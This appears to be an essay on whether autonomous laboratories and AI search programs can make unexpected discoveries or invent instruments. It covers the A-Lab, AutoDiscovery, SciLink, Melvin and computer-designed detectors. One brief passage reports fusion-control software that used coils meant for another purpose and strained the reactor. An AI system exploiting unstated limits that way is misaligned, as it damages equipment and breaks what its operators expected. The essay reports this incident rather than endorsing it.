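The A-Lab, in Berkeley, makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and their colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software identified each product by comparing its X-ray diffraction pattern with the pattern expected from the target. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists objected that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They argued that in many of the products, different metal atoms were probably mixed at random across the same set of positions instead of arranged in the predicted order, and that chemists already knew of the disordered versions.

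Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Nature* with an *Author Correction*, which said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. They withdrew one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

If the critics were right about even a few of the products, the A-Lab sometimes made something other than its target and recorded a success. This way of missing a surprise differs from the one in the antibiotic example because the software would have classified an unexpected result as the expected one. A chemist trying to identify a powder may notice a difference that software misses when it measures only how well the powder matches a target. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* concludes from the dispute that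 doing physical experiments does not remove the risk of misinterpreting the results.

People do the experiments for FutureHouse's Robin, so it is not an autonomous laboratory. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes the system's search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the retina. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells in the eye to clear away debris. People tested the drugs it suggested, and Robin analysed the data. The most promising candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another purpose. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that includes tests on cells taken directly from human eyes. Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

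Robin also proposed measuring which genes became more or less active in the treated cells. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that a gene called ABCA1 became more active, which may help explain how the drug works. This is the closest any of the four systems came to an unsought finding, since nobody had named that gene beforehand. However, the experiment was designed to show which genes changed, and when researchers measure thousands of genes, a few usually stand out. Human analysts reached the same conclusions from the raw data, according to Clinical Laboratory International, so the result is probably not an error in Robin's analysis.

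*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes the catalyst work of Edward Sargent and his colleagues. Robots made powders of metal alloys, and a parallel testing system measured 30 catalysts in two hours. The account attributes much of the success to how the team built chemists' expertise into the learning loop. The account mentions no findings that the team was not looking for.

Scientific papers often leave out incidental results, so these reports do not prove that nothing unexpected happened. But a company or university whose robots had made an important discovery by accident would have had good reason to announce it. The lack of such announcements is some evidence that these laboratories rarely make accidental discoveries, or rarely recognise them, but it is weak evidence because there have been few such laboratories and most are recent.

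### Rewarding surprise

Researchers can reward software for finding something new instead of for reaching a fixed goal. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman found that programs that search for novelty can solve problems that programs aiming directly for the solution fail to solve, according to *The Prepared Mind*, an essay on automated laboratories. But novelty alone is an imprecise guide, because almost any change to an experiment produces something slightly new.

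Bayesian surprise is more specific. It measures how far a result changes a stated belief. If *p* is the probability that a system gives a hypothesis before an experiment and *q* is the probability afterwards, the surprise in bits is

*q* log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives about 1.97 bits, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 gives only about 0.02.

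In the antibiotic example, suppose the software gives the bacteria a 98 per cent chance of surviving, and the cloudiness reading reduces this to 1 per cent. The surprise is about 5.5 bits, which would stand out in any list. The yield would not, because if 70 per cent of designs produce none of the chemical, another zero gives only about half a bit of surprise. The method would therefore have caught the antibiotic only if the designers had set up the software to predict survival as well as yield.

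*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for results that greatly change a language model's belief in a hypothesis. The system analyses a dataset and performs no laboratory experiments. A person supplies the data without a question, and language models propose a hypothesis, write a program to test it on the data and interpret the output. To estimate belief, the system asks a model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then asks 30 more times with the result added to the prompt.

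The system combines the two sets of answers, so the first set still counts towards the final belief. The original version counted a result as a surprise only if the average belief crossed 0.5. Under this strict rule, if 27 of the 30 answers were "true" before the result and 6 of 30 were afterwards, the combined belief fell only from 0.88 to 0.55, and the system recorded no surprise. A revision in February 2026 replaced the rule with a reward that grows with the change in average belief. The revision also lets the model choose from five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or decline to comment.

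AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results above it. It decides which branch to extend by calculating

*s*/*n* + *C*√(2 ln *N*/*n*),

where *s* is the number of surprises in the branch so far, *n* is the number of times the search has visited it, *N* is the number of visits to the branch above, and *C* sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. With *C* = 1 and *N* = 100, a branch with 5 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.93, while one with no surprises in 4 visits scores 1.52, so the neglected branch comes next.

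The researchers tried this on 21 datasets, from biology to finance, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than the other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. Its advantage over a simpler tree search disappeared when they replaced the language model, GPT-4o, with the reasoning model o4-mini. Both models are old by late 2026, so current models may not show the same gain.

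A surprise to a language model may be common knowledge to scientists, so the researchers also asked people to judge 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets. People were surprised by about 67 per cent of the hypotheses that the system had found by Bayesian surprise, and by 11 per cent of those it had found by asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising. The roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in *The Prepared Mind* that ChatGPT can answer when asked what surprises it about a result. The difference between the two methods suggests that, at least for GPT-4o, such answers were a poor guide to what would surprise a person.

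The 67 per cent figure deserves some caution. The judges had at least a master's degree in science, engineering or mathematics, but they were recruited online and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They also rated the hypotheses found by Bayesian surprise as no more useful than the others. Most of the surprises were effects that the model had predicted but the data did not support. Some of the datasets are small, so a real effect might not have shown up in them.

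### Checking every observation against the literature

*Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) describes SciLink, a system for microscope images and spectra. SciLink turns everything it detects in the data, including things unrelated to the experiment's purpose, into short claims. It rewrites each claim as a question, such as whether anyone has seen a certain defect in a certain material, and sends the question to a program that searches published papers. A language model then scores the claim's novelty from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a challenge to established theory). SciLink can also set up a simulation of the new feature or recommend the next measurement.

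Yao and colleagues demonstrated SciLink on three materials, chosen to show how the system works, and do not claim any new discoveries. In an image of a very thin sheet of molybdenum disulphide, SciLink found lines of missing sulphur atoms and scored this 2 because others had reported it. A claim based on an image of disordered graphene oxide scored 3, as did the hypothesis that followed an expert's suggestion to consider wrinkles in the sheet. For a film of an organic semiconductor, the main finding scored 2, but SciLink recommended rescanning a few bright spots in steps of 5 nanometres.

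SciLink addresses the problem of the objective by examining observations whether or not they help with the experiment's goal. Its weakness is that it scores observations for novelty, which is different from importance. Fleming's first observation of his mould would have earned a low score, because others had already reported moulds killing bacteria, yet it led to penicillin. An instrument fault such as a loose cable could score very highly, because researchers rarely publish papers about such faults.

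The researchers acknowledge other limits. The software looks for interesting features and sometimes overinterprets the data. When they wrote, the literature program could not read figures, so it could wrongly label a published finding as new. The simulations can take hours or days, while many microscopes produce data in seconds or minutes. A proper test would also need a lot of unpublished data, because otherwise there is little chance of finding anything new.

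### Telling a discovery from a fault

Both AutoDiscovery and SciLink can list odd results, but a blocked tube or a mislabelled sample also produces odd results. King lists the ability to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment among the advances that more autonomous systems will need.

In the antibiotic example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fault kills the bacteria in one run in 500, and that one design in 10,000 produces an antibiotic. A dead culture is then 20 times as likely to be caused by a fault as by an antibiotic. If the run is repeated, a random fault has only a 1 in 500 chance of happening again, whereas an antibiotic will kill the bacteria every time. If the bacteria die again, the odds are therefore 25 to 1 in favour of the antibiotic.

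That comparison leaves out designs that harm bacteria for uninteresting reasons, such as using up too much of the cell's energy. If one design in 100 does this, these designs outnumber antibiotics 100 to 1. Because both kill the bacteria every time, the laboratory needs another kind of experiment to separate them. It could filter the dead culture and add the fluid to ordinary bacteria, which should survive unless the fluid contains something that kills them. Somebody has to think of that experiment, and the robots must be able to perform it.

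The policy adds few runs in this case. Out of 10,000 designs, about 121 would kill their bacteria. Repeating those leaves about 101, and testing the fluid from each of these brings the total to 222 extra runs, or about 2 per cent. A laboratory that needs a day for each batch of runs could easily fit these in. The same policy would be much more burdensome for animal studies or clinical trials, where each repeat can take months.

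The extra work also grows quickly as the software watches for more kinds of abnormal result. Suppose a laboratory records 100 independent quantities in every run, and each looks abnormal by chance 1 per cent of the time. Then 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, of runs will contain something abnormal, and repeating them all would add more than half to the workload. Human laboratories would have a similar amount of extra work if they repeated every unexpected result, since more than half of the results that Fugelsang and colleagues counted differed from the prediction. Adding sensors therefore makes the laboratory less likely to miss a discovery, but it also produces more false alarms. Raising the threshold for calling a result abnormal reduces the false alarms but risks discarding a weak sign of something important.

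Repeating an experiment also fails to expose a persistent fault. If a bottle of nutrient contains a poison, every culture fed from it will die, however many times the robot tries. A control culture with an ordinary plasmid would reveal this if it were fed from the same bottle, but it may miss errors in the robot's instructions that affect only certain designs. King recommends reproducing results in other laboratories instead of only repeating them on the same equipment.

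Current systems handle parts of this problem. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026) describes a language model that supervises the analysis of light passing through thin films, tested on 203 gallium oxide films from an earlier autonomous experiment. The model accepts valid results unchanged. If the analysis fails, it adjusts certain settings within fixed limits and tries again. If there is still no defensible value, it records "not a number". This is a sensible way to keep errors out of the data, but a film with unusual optical properties might also be recorded as "not a number", and it would go unnoticed unless a person or another program looked through the failures.

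Other reports suggest that AI-run laboratories still need people to deal with faults. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that some laboratories can detect when a procedure has gone wrong, but that methods for recovering reliably are still immature. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that a system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory checks its own instructions to a robot for errors but still needs an expert to supervise it.

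### Trained observers and complete records

*The Prepared Mind* argues that automation could remove the people who notice odd results. Its main example is work for which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel shared the 1981 medicine prize. In 1958 they were recording from single cells in the part of a cat's brain that handles vision while projecting spots of light onto a screen. For about a month, nothing they tried made the cells respond. Then a cell began firing rapidly as Hubel slid a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, and it fired less when they rotated the slide. This was the first evidence that such cells detect edges at particular angles. A former student of Wiesel's says other laboratories had better equipment and missed the effect.

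A machine that changed the images electronically would have cast no shadow, so the accident could not have happened. But if a robot had used the same glass slides, its records might have revealed the effect. A program could have compared the times when the cell fired with the times when the slide moved and found that they matched. Someone would still have had to work out the cause, because the shadow would not have been in the records.

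The main reply to the worry raised in the essay is that machines keep much better records than people. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* says that robot scientists record experiments in far greater detail than most human scientists can, which makes the work easier to reproduce. Dunbar found that people's memories are less reliable. Detailed records also let a better program search old runs for anomalies that an earlier one missed, though they help only if a person or program goes back to look at them. However, the OECD essay also lists noticing a significant discovery among the abilities that AI systems would still need for Nobel-level work.

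In *The Prepared Mind*, Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra AI, describes failures that automated equipment does not report, such as growth in a plate's negative control, the sample that should stay empty. She claims that a good scientist would notice this growth but a system built to maximise output would not. She is too pessimistic about this example, because a designer can easily program the software to reject any plate with growth in the control. Rules for oddities that nobody has seen before are much harder to write.

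The essay also argues that, over the long term, fewer people may learn to recognise when something is wrong or interesting if robots take over laboratory work. The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein says that some of his best ideas came during mindless pipetting, and that students learn from years of failed experiments. The historian Marc Aidinoff adds that companies building automated laboratories hire former graduate students and will have none to hire if universities stop training them.

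This worry is plausible, but the evidence consists mostly of interviews, and some of it counts against the worry. Firestein says that the work for his thesis in the 1980s would now take a few days, and biology has not obviously suffered from such improvements. A graduate student interviewed for the essay said that laboratory work leaves her too little time to think. Nobody seems to have compared scientists who trained with robots to those who trained without them. If the worry is justified, the effects may not become clear for decades, because many of today's senior scientists trained at the bench.

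People can also contribute without watching every run. In the antibiotic example, about 100 of the 10,000 designs killed their bacteria again when the laboratory repeated the run. A biologist who spent ten minutes on each design's records could review them all in about 17 hours, and might recognise something that the test of the fluid could not detect.

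## Whether AI can invent new instruments

An autonomous laboratory can record only what its sensors detect, and so far people have chosen and built the sensors. Software might design instruments that nobody has thought of. The most direct evidence comes from the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, who since 2014 have used computers to search for new optical experiments.

### Quantum experiments from a virtual toolbox

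Krenn's first program, Melvin, searched for ways to entangle several photons, the particles of light. Entangled photons share one quantum state, so measurements of them match in ways classical physics cannot explain. If both photons in a pair can be red or both green, the entanglement has two dimensions, and adding blue makes three.

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) introduced the program. It randomly arranges crystals, beam splitters, holograms and other standard parts on a virtual table, calculates the state of the photons that come out, and reports any set-up that produces the desired kind of entanglement. It also saves useful groups of parts, so later searches can use each group as a single part.

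Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, give an example with 120 choices for each part of a set-up, so 15 parts allow 120<sup>15</sup>, or about 10<sup>31</sup>, arrangements, far too many to try. They made the search manageable by accepting any state that a physicist could easily convert into the target, and by discarding hopeless set-ups before the slowest calculations.

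Melvin took about five hours of processor time to design a set-up that entangles three photons in three dimensions. Physicists demonstrated it in a laboratory more than three years later. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a review, credits the approach with about a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. A later program produced the designs in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022). These set-ups manipulate light, so they are instruments in a broad sense, but none has been nearly as influential as X-ray diffraction.

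Melvin also surprised its author, Krenn, whose account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He had given the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed that 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the limit. A week later it had found a set-up with ten. There, all the photons come from one crystal or all come from the other, and nothing reveals which, so the choice of crystal adds to the entanglement.

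Leonard Mandel and his colleagues had published the underlying technique in 1991, but Krenn did not know of it and had not put it in the toolbox. Nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. Krenn's group worked out by hand how to extend it, and noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources (1, 1, 6 and 6,240) matched a known sequence in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists can now translate questions about such experiments into graph theory, and several groups have confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory. This was a Mertonian discovery in Yaqub's terms, because Krenn wanted more complex entanglement and got it by an unplanned route.

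### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, applied a similar approach to a much larger instrument. They began by estimating how many detectors one could build from a laser, *n* beam splitters and *m* mirrors. If one ignores layouts in which the light travels in loops, the number is

2<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1)] × (3*n* + *m*)! / [(3*n*)! *m*!].

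The first term counts the ways to orient the beam splitters, the second the ways to place them, and the third the ways to distribute the mirrors among the beams. Adding up all the combinations of beam splitters and mirrors gives 225 layouts with three parts and 59,759 with five. Each layout also has continuous settings, such as distances and laser power.

Searching through separate layouts is hard for a computer, so the researchers started with one layout that contains many others. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can move gradually from one layout to another.

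A standard simulator called Finesse calculates how well each version would work. The program tries to reduce a cost that amounts to

∫ log *S*(*f*) d*f* + penalties,

where *S*(*f*) is the detector's noise at frequency *f* divided by its response to a gravitational wave. The penalties rise when too much laser power passes through the parts or reaches the light sensor. In practice the program checks 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, it produced useless designs that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies it was checking.

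The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours and produced more than 50 designs. The researchers compared these designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. They first adjusted Voyager's settings for each target, so any remaining gain had to come from a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest predicted gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20 to 5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
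| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10 to 30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200 to 1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800 to 3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These gains could let astronomers detect many more events, because the volume of space that a detector covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity. For neutron stars, sensitivity improved by an average factor of 4.1, so the detector might record about 69 (4.1³) times as many events.

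However, the main comparison left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors. When the researchers calculated it for simplified versions of the best designs, some designs were unacceptably noisy, so the researchers had to search again with a minimum distance of 5 metres between parts instead of 10 centimetres. The general-purpose design also needs better mirror coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies. The designs exist only in simulation, and the history of LIGO suggests that unexpected noise would take years to remove.

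### Microscopes

*XLuminA* (Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues, 2023) used the same strategy for microscopes. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half a wavelength of light. Stefan Hell won his Nobel Prize for STED microscopy, which gets around this limit. One laser beam makes molecules in the specimen glow, and a second, doughnut-shaped beam switches off those around the edge, which leaves a much smaller glowing spot in the middle.

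Rodríguez and colleagues gave their program a virtual table of lasers, beam splitters and devices that reshape light, with about four million adjustable numbers. The program searched for small, bright spots by minimising the bright spot's area divided by its brightness. It rediscovered the doughnut-shaped beam. It then combined that beam with a sharp-focusing method that other physicists had published in 2003, and the simulated spot was smaller than in ordinary STED. The researchers knew of no earlier description of this combination, but they did not build it or claim that it could be built.

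The rediscovery of STED is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had written the switching-off effect into the simulation. The program worked out how to shape the beams, but Hell's more important idea was that switching molecules off could sharpen an image.

### Why people struggle to understand the designs

Working out why one of these computer-designed experiments works usually takes weeks, according to Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. The program outputs a layout and its settings but no explanation, and the score doesn't reward designs that people can follow. Melvin's results are relatively easy to understand because they usually involve a few possible states with simple probabilities. A detector with over a hundred interacting settings is much harder. In one of the new designs, for example, a single beam splitter does work that LIGO divides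 between two mirrors.

The researchers give somewhat different accounts of how well they understood the detectors. In the 2023 paper, they identified the main mechanisms in several designs. One uses 10-gram mirrors that move under the pressure of light and amplify the signal about a thousandfold. But Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis, the team still could not explain why the designs worked. Perhaps they understood the separate mechanisms but not why the combination was so effective.

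People can check a design they do not understand by running it through independent software. But they need to understand it to apply the same idea elsewhere, and they would struggle to repair a detector without knowing what each part was for. Krenn's group had already made designs for quantum experiments easier to understand in 2021 with Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary connection. Krenn and Champion say that people can usually understand Theseus's solutions immediately.

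### What a simulator leaves out

An inventor can recombine known parts, put a known effect to a new use, or exploit an effect nobody knew about. A simulator built on known physics can help with the first two, but it cannot reveal an unknown effect.

Suppose a set-up *x* in reality produces *F*(*x*) + *G*(*x*), where *F* follows from the physics in the simulator and *G* comes from physics that nobody has discovered. A program can calculate *F* for billions of set-ups and find consequences that surprise the people who wrote it, as Melvin did, but it cannot find *G* because *G* does not affect the score.

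A program that tests its designs on real hardware does not have this limitation. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell let a program connect transistors on a circuit board, measured the output, and kept and varied the best circuits. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, and had deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when they examined its output, they found that it was not oscillating stably. It had turned the tracks on the board into an aerial and was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

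Adrian Thompson had a similar experience with a reconfigurable chip. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), his circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on that chip's manufacturing quirks. A simulator would probably have left out both the temperature and the quirks.

Physicists already understood radio reception and the effects of temperature, so neither experiment revealed anything new to science. But both show that a search on real equipment can exploit effects its designers never considered, as a machine would have to do to find an unknown effect. Somebody would then have to recognise the effect, and Bird and Layzell learned about the radio only because they looked at the signal instead of accepting the score.

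### Which past tools a machine could have designed

Many of the most important tools of the past relied on effects that scientists already knew.

| Tool | What it relied on | When scientists learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | A combination of known steps | By 1971 |
| Electron microscope | Magnetic coils can focus electrons | 1926 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves | 1938 |
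| Maser, 1954, and STED, 1994 | Light can make an excited molecule give up its energy | 1917 |
| X-ray photography | X-rays | 1895, unexpectedly |
| Green fluorescent protein, a marker for living cells | A protein from a jellyfish | 1962 |
| Optogenetics | A light-operated channel in an alga | 2002 to 2003 |
| CRISPR gene editing | A bacterial defence system | From 2007 |

The first four rows list tools that a machine could in principle have proposed from the existing literature. LIGO belongs with them, since general relativity predicted gravitational waves. The tools in the last four rows depended on something that somebody first had to find in nature, so a machine could have proposed them only afterwards.

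These examples are hand-picked, so their proportions mean little. Krauss's list of the ten most productive tools is a somewhat fairer test because he compiled it for another purpose. None of the ten clearly relied on an effect that was unknown when work on it began. X-ray diffraction comes closest, because Laue's team did not know whether X-rays were waves. So existing knowledge may be enough to propose a larger share of great tools than of great discoveries.

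The long delays also suggest there are more tools to find this way. The effect behind the maser was published 37 years before anyone built one, and 77 years before Hell proposed using the effect in a microscope. Developing parts took some of that time, but a program that systematically matched known effects with unsolved measurement problems might have shortened the delays.

Biology looks less favourable for AI-invented instruments, because its tools often come from evolved molecules that nobody could have predicted. Programs that design proteins may reduce this dependence. But somebody has to think a protein that opens when light hits it is possible before asking for one, and many biologists doubted this until Hegemann and Nagel demonstrated one.

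### From a blueprint to a working device

A correct design can still fail in the laboratory. The Dutch physicist Cornelis Gorter looked for nuclear magnetic resonance in 1936 and again in 1942 but found nothing, probably because his samples were unsuitable. Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell succeeded a few years later and shared the 1952 physics prize.

Devices match their designs more closely where engineers can make parts very accurately. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) observes that superconducting circuits usually behave much as their designs predict, which makes them well suited to automated design. The Wendelstein 7-X fusion reactor in Germany is a far larger example. Physicists proposed this type of reactor in the 1950s, but its magnetic fields were too complicated to shape well until computers could calculate them. Wendelstein has 50 computer-designed superconducting coils.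 It cost about a billion dollars and began operating in 2015.

Designers also rely on many rules they never write down. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained software to control the hot gas in a different type of fusion reactor. The software amazed the physicists by holding the gas steady for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. Nobody had told the software to avoid those coils because no engineer would have used them that way.

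Improvised tools pose the opposite problem, since the useful part may be missing from the list of permitted parts. Melvin could use Mandel's technique because its permitted parts happened to allow it, but it could not have added a new part. A toolbox for experiments on graphite would probably not have included used adhesive tape. A language model trained on text about tape might suggest it, but somebody would still have to try it and spot the few thin flakes.

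Robots cannot yet do much of this work. King credits Jan Żytkow and his colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Such systems still mostly operate instruments that people have built and connected. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that researchers are developing robots that assemble experiments as well as run them. King thinks people remain better at the practical side of experiments, including knowledge that is hard to put into words. Inventors need a lot of this knowledge because there are no written instructions for a new instrument.

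Whether it makes sense to test ideas on real hardware or in simulation depends partly on cost. The parts for each of Krauss's ten prototypes cost less than $10,000 in today's money, while LIGO cost almost $300 million to build, enough to buy parts for 30,000 such prototypes. If each took one person six months to build and test, however, they would take 15,000 person-years, so labour would be a much tighter limit than materials. Robots that could build and repair equipment would therefore make it far more practical to try strange ideas on real hardware, including ones that no simulator can assess. Simulation is much more valuable for a large detector, because nobody can afford many attempts.

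### AI as a scientific instrument

Some people regard AI itself as a new scientific instrument, comparable to the telescope. On this view, its main effect may be to show people things they were not looking for. This would fit Krauss's argument that new tools explain most serendipity.

Strictly speaking, software is a technique rather than an instrument, because it detects nothing by itself. Unlike a telescope, which collects light that no eye has seen, a program can only reveal what already follows from its data or equations. But a consequence that people had overlooked can surprise them as much as a new observation. Krenn says of the paper on Melvin's ten-dimensional result that none of its authors invented the central idea, and that they only analysed the computer's output.

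*Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) describes a more recent example, AI-Mandel, in which language models propose ideas for quantum experiments and PyTheus tries to design them. The models get a few random paper summaries and a pair of concepts that nobody has yet combined, but no particular problem to solve. They produced 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. The researchers considered seven the most interesting and developed two into papers. While analysing one of these, they noticed by accident that part of the design was a new form of quantum teleportation, which transfers one particle's state to another.

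In that case the machine produced the unexpected result and people recognised it, much as they might with a telescope. People had to look through many ideas to find the seven, which were only about 4 per cent of those with a working design. The language model, o4-mini, is old by late 2026, and newer ones might produce better ideas or do more of the recognising. If they did more of the recognising, the comparison with a telescope would no longer fit, because a telescope does not interpret what it shows.

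How many unexpected results an AI system reports also depends on how people set up its search. In the search that led to the ten-dimensional result, Krenn's group had asked for many kinds of entanglement instead of one particular state. Melvin found 21 kinds, and 20 of them stayed within the limit of nine dimensions. If the group had asked only for one of those 20, the program would probably not have reported the ten-dimensional one.
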